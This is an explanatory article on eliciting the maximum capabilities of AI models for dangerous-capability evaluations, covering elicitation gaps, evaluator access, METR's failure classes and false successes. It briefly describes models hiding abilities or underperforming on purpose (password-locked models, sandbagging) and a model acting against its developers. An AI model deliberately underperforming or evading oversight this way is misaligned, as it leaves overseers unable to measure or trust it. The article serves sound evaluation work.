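# Eliciting maximum capabilities from large language and multimodal models

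## What elicitation is, and why a low score proves little

Capability elicitation means finding out the most that a trained AI model can do. Evaluators do this by wording their requests better, giving the model tools or more computing time, or training it further. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, or because the test was flawed, for example if the instructions were cut off, a tool was missing, or the model ran out of space to work. Evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. Developers base decisions about training and release partly on such scores, so an evaluator who mistakes a flawed test for a weak model can lead them to approve a dangerous one.

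### The basic terms

A *large language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text, fragment by fragment. Instead of following rules written by hand, it relies on a great many internal numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this training into pre-training, which takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad base of information, and post-training, which refines the model for use. A *multimodal model* takes in images, audio or video as well as text.

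The *prompt* is whatever goes into the model, such as a question, a page of instructions or a photograph. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are short fragments of text. OpenAI estimates in its help pages that a token is about four characters of English, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. Images and other files are also converted into tokens, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Those tokens count as output even if the user never sees them, so a limit on tokens also limits how long the model can work.

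A model by itself only produces text. A *scaffold*, or harness, is the program around it that turns the text into actions. Typically, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a computer and adds the result to the next prompt. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. A model in such a loop is called an *agent*. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Unlike a new prompt or scaffold, it changes the model's weights.

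### Capability, ceiling and gap

A model's *capability* is what it can do under some feasible set-up, as opposed to what it does by default. *Elicitation* is any effort after the main training to bring out its best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI), lists methods that include prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. AISI cites research estimating that such methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute.

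A little notation makes the remaining terms exact. Let $s(e)$ be the share of a set of tasks that a model solves under set-up $e$, meaning one particular combination of prompt, scaffold, token limit and so on. Let $E$ be all the set-ups that a stated kind and amount of effort could produce. The *ceiling* for that effort is

$$C(E) = \max_{e \in E} s(e).$$

An evaluator only ever tries some of these set-ups, a subset $T$ of $E$, and the best of them cannot beat the ceiling:

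$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \le C(E).$$

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score an evaluation obtained and the score a better set-up would have obtained. The largest possible gap is the difference between the two sides of that inequality. Because nobody has observed $C(E)$, evaluators mostly learn the size of a gap after somebody else gets a higher score with the same model.

The ceiling is undefined until $E$ is stated, because without a limit, "some feasible set-up" would include a scaffold that contains the answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear boundary on how much elicitation to do.

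Not everyone defines capability by the best case. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses an average: a model has a capability if its mean score, over many queries $q$ and many prompts $p$, stays significantly above a baseline $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[m(q,p)] \ge \tau,$$

and survives minor changes of wording. A model that solves a problem under one prompt in fifty would usually fail this test. For someone choosing a tool for daily work that seems the right verdict. For someone worried about an attacker it is the wrong one, because the attacker needs only the one prompt and can reuse it. The same paper separates latent capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model's internal states can bring out, from absent ones, which the model must acquire by training. The distinction is useful, though fine-tuning blurs it: a short course of training can uncover an old skill or teach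 a new one, and the score afterwards may look the same.

### One success against many failures

If a model solves a task once without cheating, it can solve that task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through Apple's review. The app went live. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on repeatedly checking whether the review had finished; the development itself took $25 worth of tokens. At one point the agent forgot where it had stored certain credentials and a person had to step in. Strictly, then, the run shows that an agent can publish an app with one reminder, and no second run is needed to establish that.

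Failures carry much less information than successes. Suppose a model fails the same task twenty times in a row under one set-up. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail all twenty attempts about 5% of the time. A thousand more failures would push that figure close to zero, but only for that set-up. The model might still succeed with another prompt, a debugger or a week of fine-tuning.

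*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity case in which the same model scored very differently in two set-ups. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of bug in which a program writes past the memory reserved for it. A project called Naptime then ran the model in a new scaffold, and the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The weights had not changed, so the original score had understated what the model could do on these tasks by a factor of twenty.

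It is harder to say how common such cases are. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports only a few known natural examples of a model having an ability that ordinary prompting failed to show. The later *The Elicitation Game* refers to numerous cases in which people brought out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. The two papers may be counting different things, and neither gives a rate, so an evaluator has no base rate for judging whether a new failure hides a capability.

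Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that models can pick up skills from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A model that appears safe because it narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task could therefore plausibly reach the required level once someone gives it the right worked examples.

Every measured score is thus a lower bound on capability, provided that its successes are real. A model may have seen the test questions during training and simply reproduce the answers, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say most developers neither track nor disclose. Kapoor and colleagues add that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark item is also precise enough for developers to train towards, so a model can excel on the test without acquiring the skill it is meant to measure. If an evaluator tries twenty set-ups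 and reports the best score, that score also partly reflects luck. Evaluators therefore need to check successes as well as explain failures.

### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know that it cannot do some harmful thing, or at least cannot do it well. That is a claim about the model's maximum capability, but measured performance falls below that maximum. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) it inserts into company code per month. The developer builds a safer proxy task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the best performance on it, and extrapolates. If the elicitation was weak, the developer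 extrapolates from a score that is too low, and the bound is too low as well.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, since no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation was optimal. They make an exception, in principle, for misuse by people, because evaluators then need to find only what human attackers could find. If evaluators are reliably better at elicitation than attackers, their failure to get dangerous help from a model is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators can gain this advantage by testing versions without safety training or by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task, but they keep it only as long as attackers cannot get the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet these conditions. They also think the argument fails outright for a model acting on its own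 against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester had elicited.

So any upper bound comes from an argument about how hard the evaluators tried, how hard anyone else is likely to try, and the margin between the two. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that the company providing a model should publish its results as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions, so that others know what it tested and what it left out. The paper also grants that a company has a rational reason to restrict access to a model if it can't bound what others will elicit.

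### How elicitation became a task of its own

The pressure came from company policies that tied decisions about training and deployment to measurements of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and, later, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly relied on what Barnett and Thiergart call a safety buffer, meaning that tests would detect weaker, precursor abilities early enough for the developer to put safeguards in place before the dangerous ones arrived. Under such a policy, a careless test set-up is a safety failure, because if the tests miss the precursor abilities, the developer won't know to add the safeguards.

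During 2024, researchers began to treat the search for a model's best performance as a procedure with its own rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, wrote guidelines for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* draws on METR's work to argue that active elicitation also helps an outside party verify that nobody has tweaked the model to fail the evaluation while it keeps the relevant abilities. Other researchers deliberately trained models to hide abilities, to test whether elicitation would recover them.

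### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a hypothetical model on twenty programming tasks. When the evaluator types in each task and reads the reply, the model solves 4. With a command line, so that it can run its code and read the error messages, it solves 9. With the command line and ten times as many tokens, it solves 12. The model is the same in all three tests, so it is unclear which score represents its capability.

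A person who pastes such tasks into a plain chat window should expect the model to solve about 4 in 20. A firm that plans to sell a coding agent at a fixed price per task cares about the score of 9, because that is what the model achieves on a budget the firm can afford. But suppose a safety policy requires extra protection for any model that can solve 10 of the 20. The evaluator then needs the score of 12, because the 9 would wrongly exempt the model. Even 12 is only a lower bound, since nobody has yet tried fine-tuning, a better prompt or a hundred times as many tokens. The evaluator knows only that three set-ups failed to solve the other eight tasks.

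The true floor may be above 12. If one of the 4 tasks the model solved by plain reply is not among the 12, then it has solved 13 different tasks, and each success counts as proof. The plain test fell short by at least 8 tasks and the ordinary command-line test by at least 3. We can only give minimums for these gaps.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the performance is really a claim about a testing configuration. For example, "the model solves 45% of the tasks" is incomplete. Another evaluator could check the result and try to beat it if the claim were "the model solves 9 of 20 tasks with a command line and the standard token limit, without fine-tuning."

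### Danger, comparison and everyday use

Judging how dangerous a model is calls for maximum elicitation, within whatever effort a realistic adversary could bring. Without it, according to AISI, evaluators may badly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could accomplish. Google DeepMind warns that if a developer releases a model widely after light testing and someone then discovers a better elicitation technique, the safeguards will turn out to have been too weak all along. Kapoor and colleagues argue that best-case demonstrations are useful for more than assessing misuse. What an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and a demonstration gives institutions time to prepare. They give the example of app stores, which should expect agents to submit spam at scale.

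Comparing models, unlike measuring one model's maximum capability, depends on treating them equally. If an evaluator spends a month on the scaffold for one model and an afternoon on the scaffold for its rival, the difference in scores partly measures the evaluator's effort. Comparing the two models' maximum capabilities would be fair in principle, but nobody knows when the search has come equally close to both. Testing both models with the same fixed set-up on many tasks usually works better, although that set-up may happen to suit one of them. A single run that took exceptional effort doesn't help with the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues say their kind of evaluation cannot cleanly rank models, because the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

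An evaluator who wants to predict everyday use needs the typical result under ordinary conditions, so maximum elicitation would mislead. A customer can infer little about the next attempt from a single success that took heavy elicitation. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, next to any best-case result. The averaging definition from *The Master Key Hypothesis* is well suited to predicting everyday use, but even a carefully measured average may not predict performance on real work. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but that real work is not a sample from that set. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable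 human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project.

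## Deciding whose effort the test should match

Before measuring how capable a model is, an evaluator has to decide which user's effort to imitate, because the same model may be harmless when a beginner types questions into a website and dangerous when a skilled team retrains it. In the notation above, this choice fixes $E$, the set of set-ups that count.

AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject, and their access to computing power. Users need subject knowledge both to write a good prompt and to judge the answer. Access to the model also matters, because someone who can reach it only through a chat window cannot fine-tune it.

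Evaluators should choose which user to match based on how they think the harm would come about. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), if the concern is an inexperienced person, the prompts should reflect that inexperience, and evaluators can take them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. If the concern is a motivated, well-funded attacker, AISI aims for more specialised elicitation.

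### Three kinds of user

The table compares three users. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send a model thousands of requests without anyone typing them.

| | Novice with a chat window | Skilled user with a large API budget | Team that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The public product, with safeguards on | Requests by program; the provider's filters and limits still apply | The model itself, with no filters or limits imposed by the provider |
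| Relevant methods | Prompts in a beginner's words, follow-up questions, tools built into the product | Systematic prompt search, custom scaffolds and tools, large token budgets, many attempts, ways round the safeguards | All the skilled user's methods, plus unrestricted fine-tuning and direct changes to the model's internal states |
| Likely error in the test | Too high, if experts write the prompts | Too low, if the evaluator spends less than the user would | Too low, if the evaluator cannot fine-tune |

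Real users don't always fit these columns. Some providers sell fine-tuning through their API, which gives paying customers part of the access that a team with the weights has. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every competent team moves into the last column, and the evaluator has to consider worst-case fine-tuning. If the weights are secret, only the developer's staff and anyone who steals them belong there.

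Users also gain new methods after the test. METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin for later improvements, whether by the developer before its next round of evaluation or by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. AISI would test again when a developer adds tools or a fine-tuning service, or when outsiders release a new agent framework, because any of these can let ordinary users do what once took a lot of money or effort.

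Some risks do not involve a user whom testers could imitate. Redwood Research distinguishes human-bounding from generalization-bounding elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers stands in for a person trying to misuse the model. In generalization-bounding elicitation, testers estimate how much harm the model could do if something in its normal work triggers dangerous behaviour. An attacker's budget limits only human-bounding elicitation.

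### A trial with real novices

Experts who imitate novices may get more out of a model than novices would. Giving novices the model and a real task can test this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a physical laboratory on five tasks based on the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Both groups were first given four hours of training in using language models.

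Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They suggest that participants may have had trouble getting the most out of the models, and report that 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. They also suggest that benchmarks capture hands-on work poorly. Since no group had an expert prompting the models, we can't tell from the trial how much either explanation contributed, or how much a skilled user could have got from the same models or from later ones.

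### The access an evaluator needs

An evaluator can imitate a user only if they have at least that user's access to the model. The developer's staff can usually arrange this, but outside evaluators depend on what the company gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it on their own data. With white-box access, they can see all of those workings and fully control how fine-tuning adjusts the model.

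Even black-box access can include a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If evaluators have only the public version, they count refusals as failures, so the score reflects refusals as well as capability. An attacker who gets past the refusals will then do better than the score suggests. For a novice using the public product, testing the helpful-only model overestimates what they can do, because it answers questions that the product would refuse.

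Besides refusals, developers' safeguards include classifiers, which are separate filters that screen prompts and answers. If evaluators can't switch them off, a filter may block a correct answer before anyone scores it. Ideally, evaluators run the same tasks with the filters on and off, since the difference in scores indicates how much protection the filters give.

Evaluators also need to read the model's raw reasoning. Without it, the score may be the same, but they lose much of the evidence that could explain it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. Reading the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, helps in a similar way, since a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because those instructions forbid it.

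A test without fine-tuning can't represent what a team with the model's weights could do, and its score may be lower than that team could get. Charnock and colleagues classify both fine-tuning on custom data and access to log-probabilities as grey-box access. Log-probabilities show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. Evaluators can use them to estimate how often a model would give a particular answer without sampling it repeatedly. Evaluators who lack them need more runs or have to accept a less certain result.

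The deepest access lets evaluators examine and change the numbers inside the model while it runs. They can then look for knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, or for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. Black-box tests can miss both. A developer can provide this access through a controlled interface or on its premises, without giving evaluators a copy of the weights. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried such methods on a closed model.

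Having little time limits what evaluators can do with every other kind of access. In one to three weeks, outside evaluators can run existing benchmarks and basic prompts, but they usually can't build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Under AISI's 2024 plan, automated tests alone take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and give low confidence that the testers have found the model's most advanced capabilities. AISI's most intensive tests, which use expert testers and sometimes include studies of human users, can take several weeks. During a long test, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version evaluators finish testing may differ from the one it releases.

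Charnock and colleagues combine these items into three levels:

- Access Level 1 gives black-box access, including a helpful-only version, raw reasoning and the option to switch off filters, for at least 20 business days.
- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and more detailed information about the developer's own tests.
- Access Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

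An evaluator with Level 1 access can imitate a skilled API user fairly well, including one who has defeated the safeguards. Imitating a team that has the model's weights requires at least Level 2. Companies have reason to hesitate before granting Level 2, because a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures make Level 2 feasible for the leading companies now.

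### Designing the experiment

Elicitation is a search for better set-ups, and a careless search can overstate or understate a model's ability. In a protocol checklist published in July 2025, AISI tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into the search. AISI's researchers also report the methods that failed so that colleagues don't have to try them again.

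A baseline is a score to compare against, usually from an ordinary set-up that no one has tried to improve. Suppose a carefully built scaffold solves 60% of the tasks. If the plain scaffold solved 58%, the extra work achieved almost nothing, perhaps because the model is near its limit or because the evaluator worked on the wrong thing. If the plain scaffold solved 20%, the extra work clearly helped, and stopping there would be rash. AISI also compares models with people, choosing experts or non-experts depending on the risk under study.

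The pilot is a small run of the whole procedure. It shows whether the tools work, the program saves its records, and the scores fall in a plausible range. Evaluators can then fix faults before spending the main budget.

The search needs a *development set*, the tasks that evaluators use to improve the set-up, and a separate *test set*, which they use only to measure the final score, because the best score found during a search is partly luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good set-ups. Each set-up solves 10 tasks on average, but if the results are independent, the best of the 20 will solve about 14. An evaluator who reports that score claims 70% for a model whose true rate is 50%. On 20 new tasks, the same set-up would solve 10 on average.

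*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives detailed advice on dividing the tasks. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, and mainly concerns automatically graded questions, though much of it applies to agents too. The guidance suggests exploring by hand with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks, and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation. No task should be in more than one set, and evaluators shouldn't look at the final set while still tuning. The guidance counts breaking this separation among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

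These percentages are only a starting point, and on a small benchmark they leave few tasks for the final score. If 25 of 100 tasks remain and the model solves about half, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. That may be too wide to show whether the model has crossed a safety threshold. With several thousand tasks, the evaluator can tune on a much smaller share, because each set's usefulness depends on how many tasks it contains.

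A separate test set doesn't help if evaluators can choose what to report after seeing the results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators pre-register their goals, design and analysis by writing them down beforehand, and document any later departure from the plan. They argue that commercial developers have a strong incentive to make their systems look good, and can do so by choosing favourable benchmarks, comparisons or measures. On a test of dangerous capability, unlike a coding benchmark, the flattering result is a low score, which a developer can get by not trying hard. A plan for such a test should therefore also commit the evaluators to a minimum amount of elicitation.

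No plan can list every prompt, because evaluators find good prompts partly by studying failures. They can decide the intended user, the budget, the test tasks, the scoring rule and the final analysis in advance, and leave the work on the development set open. If they later find that a tool was broken, they can repair it and rerun the test, as long as they report it.

### Legal requirements and company practice

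The European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or they can choose not to sign it and show compliance by other means.

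The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods. These methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. One test may not match both, since a model sold to office workers may also attract skilled attackers.

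According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Charnock and colleagues interpret Appendix 3.4 to mean that giving evaluators at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Evaluators of the two Claude models had one week. The Code also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose Level 1 as the minimum and Level 2 as the current state of the art, but concede that others may interpret the text differently.

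Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation methods that the three companies reported using on particular models in 2025. This is evidence of what the companies do, not of what their frameworks require. Newer models have since replaced the ones it covered.

| Reported method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
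|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts or longer runs | Five attempts on a virology test; flexible token limits in cybersecurity | Twelve attempts in cybersecurity; repeated runs on coding and machine-learning tasks | 10–50 attempts in cybersecurity; different run lengths in machine-learning research |
| Scaffolds and tools | Both, in cybersecurity and weapons-related tests | Tools in cybersecurity; scaffolds "where relevant" | Scaffolds in several areas; tools in cybersecurity |
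| Prompt improvement | Revised prompts after studying failures in weapons-related tests | "Where relevant" | In cybersecurity and weapons-related tests |
| Helpful-only model | In weapons-related tests | "Where relevant" | Not listed |

All three companies reported testing their models with more than plain questions and answers, but some gave more detail than others. Anthropic named the areas where it used a helpful-only model and revised its prompts. OpenAI did not specify which tests used custom training, scaffolds or improved prompts, so readers can't tell whether refusals lowered a particular score. The institute's comparison doesn't list a helpful-only version for Google DeepMind, but the company may have used one without reporting it.

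Different numbers of attempts also make the scores hard to compare. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 41% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and a 72% chance in twelve. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for five other models: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

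## Reading the first runs for false failures and false successes

A first run of the tasks gives an evaluator a score and a set of transcripts. Each transcript records everything the model wrote, every command the scaffold executed and every result that came back during one attempt at a task. Evaluators read the transcripts before they try to improve the set-up, because the score doesn't distinguish false successes and false failures from real ones. A model may pass a task because it had seen the answer before or found a way to fool the scorer.

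In March 2024 METR published a procedure for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without evaluators having to do all of it. They do the basic elicitation, look at what still goes wrong, and treat the faults that would be easy to fix as already fixed.

### METR's procedure step by step

Evaluators start with basic elicitation. METR asks for at least some fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and working independently, as well as the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and continue with tasks too long for its context window. Evaluators who have several versions of the model or scaffold use whichever performs best. If a new model is noticeably worse than older ones at basics such as using a tool in the right format, evaluators should check the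 set-up first.

Evaluators then run the model on the development set. For every run that falls short of full marks, somebody reads the transcript and works out why. The causes go into three classes:

| | Spurious failure | Real failure | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A small fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks | There is no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill | A fix is easy for this task but may cause trouble on others |
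| Examples | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads certain websites |
| On the development set | Fix every one | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them by hand |
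| On the test set | Repair the run, repeat it or count it as a success | Let it stand | Let it stand if the evaluators worked on it earlier; otherwise treat it as spurious |

Refusals count as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove them. METR treats related behaviors the same way. For example, a model may claim it can't use the internet when the scaffold gives it access, do half the task and suggest that somebody else finish it, or wait for an approval that nobody will give. But refusals should stay in the score when a test imitates a novice using the public product.

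METR offers a more detailed test for bad habits of this kind. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, evaluators should be able to train a model such as GPT-4 to recognise it, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. One more line in the prompt can correct a model that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are, but no single instruction will help a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use, so that failure is real. A failure is also spurious if it comes from missing information that evaluators can put in every prompt, such as today's date or a description of the tools. But a hint that helps with only one task would give away part of the answer.

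METR tells evaluators to treat the browsing tool problem in the table as underperformance by the agent, even though it looks like a bug and bugs are always spurious. This is because repairing the tool may mean writing special code for each troublesome website, which would fit the agent to these particular tasks, much as choosing a prompt by its score on them would. Deliberate failure doesn't clearly belong to any of the classes, and a transcript may not reveal it.

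The evaluators keep reading, fixing and rerunning on the development set until they meet two conditions. They must have fixed or patched every spurious failure, and they must have either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the five most important causes and found that new types keep appearing. Addressing a real failure means seriously trying to remove it, even if the attempt fails. METR gives no derivation for the number five, which looks like a practical limit on work that could otherwise go on forever.

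The evaluators run the test set only at this point, and they read its failures too. If a failure is spurious, they can correct the fault and repeat the run, patch the fault and let the run continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They count the remaining failures as real. The evaluators must explain every failed run in writing, so an outside reviewer can check their work. The reviewer looks for failures that the evaluators also saw on the development set and could have fixed but didn't.

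At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to claim that no such way exists, and METR concedes that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. In the companion protocol, METR's standard is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. The best way to check this is to have another team try to improve it.

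### Patterns that no single transcript shows

Some faults are easier to see in the results as a whole. The success rate should approach 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the score on the development set is far above the score on the test set, the evaluators may have tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. METR also gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts at one task. Scores this uneven might mean that the instructions have several reasonable readings, that the task sometimes crashes, or that a lucky guess can earn high marks.

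Variation between runs doesn't prove that a task is faulty, though. METR reports that success can vary a lot between runs with the same agent and prompt, even when evaluators turn off the deliberate randomness in how the model picks its words. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator would have to read the runs with mixed results to find out whether the task was faulty or near the limit of what the model could do.

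### Where the classes are weak

METR acknowledged that when it published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation, and no experiment had confirmed that the three types of failure were natural groups or responded to elicitation as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only."

Spurious failures can be hard to distinguish from trade-offs. In the lists of examples, giving up with plenty of tokens left is a spurious failure, while giving up too easily on a particular approach is a trade-off. A transcript in which the model abandons its method after two errors and then submits a poor answer could fit either description. The choice affects the score, because evaluators can count a spurious failure as a success but may leave a trade-off as a failure. Two careful teams could therefore report different results from the same runs. If they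 publish their written explanations, readers can see where they disagree.

METR later gave a simpler account of its own work, in which staff try out a new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and make whatever changes they need to deal with spurious failures. They then run each test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks down or the tasks need repair. METR doesn't mention trade-offs or the rule about five causes in this account, and gives more space to the checks at the end, when staff look for successes that the model didn't earn and for runs that had too few tokens.

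### Broken tasks

A model can fail because the task is impossible or the scoring is wrong. For example, a necessary file may be missing, or the instructions may allow a sensible interpretation that earns no marks. Some faults affect only the agent. A website that let human testers in may block the agent because it behaves like a bot, or a timed step may expire while the agent waits for a busy model server. METR classes all of these failures as spurious.

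How much these errors matter depends on the measure. METR usually sums up a model's results as a *50% time horizon*. To calculate it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that length, and reports the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. METR staff had examined many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Many of the failures looked genuine, but seven tasks were faulty because their instructions were ambiguous or they relied on something the agent didn't have. Excluding those seven tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 28 minutes.

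That is an increase of 28%, and the new estimate is well within the original 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. But METR calls the procedure highly biased because staff looked for faults only in failed runs, so a task that was easier than intended would have stayed in the set.

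Broken tasks account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose that 7 tasks in a set of 100 are impossible. If a model solves 20 tasks, the impossible ones account for 7 of its 80 failures, or 9%. If a later model gets stuck at 88, they account for 7 of its 12 failures, or 58%. An evaluator who assumes that this model has reached its limit would be wrong about the cause of most of its failures.

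The fault may even be in the copy of the model being tested. Midway through the same evaluation, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was using and that it should ideally rerun the tests, which METR did. METR might never have found the problem by reading the transcripts carefully, since it had no correct version to compare with.

### Memorised answers, lucky guesses and lenient scorers

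People worried about under-elicitation pay less attention to false successes than to false failures. But the one firm conclusion an evaluator can draw is that a model can solve a task it has solved, and false successes can make that conclusion wrong.

Memorisation is the hardest to prove. Evaluators can try to prevent it by choosing tasks with no published solution and asking developers to remove likely solutions from the training data. If they still suspect it, METR wants specific evidence before they exclude a task. That evidence could include an agent quoting an existing solution at length, scoring highly while its reasoning shows little understanding, or writing a finished program at the first attempt when the task normally takes repeated debugging. An unusually high score isn't enough, because evaluators could then discard a model's best results simply for being good. Once they have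 evidence that memorisation raised the score significantly, they drop the task and reweight the rest.

Lucky guesses are easier to estimate. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $c$ of the tasks and guesses at all the others, with a chance $g$ of guessing correctly. Its expected score $p$ is

$$p = c + (1-c)g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{p-g}{1-g}.$$

If a model scores 40% on questions with ten possible answers, it knew the answers to about 33% of them. This correction assumes that the model guesses at random when it doesn't know. A model that can rule out half the options will guess better than chance, and arguably deserves some credit for that. For tasks with open answers, METR suggests looking at the hardest ones, where any success may mean that a guess can score well.

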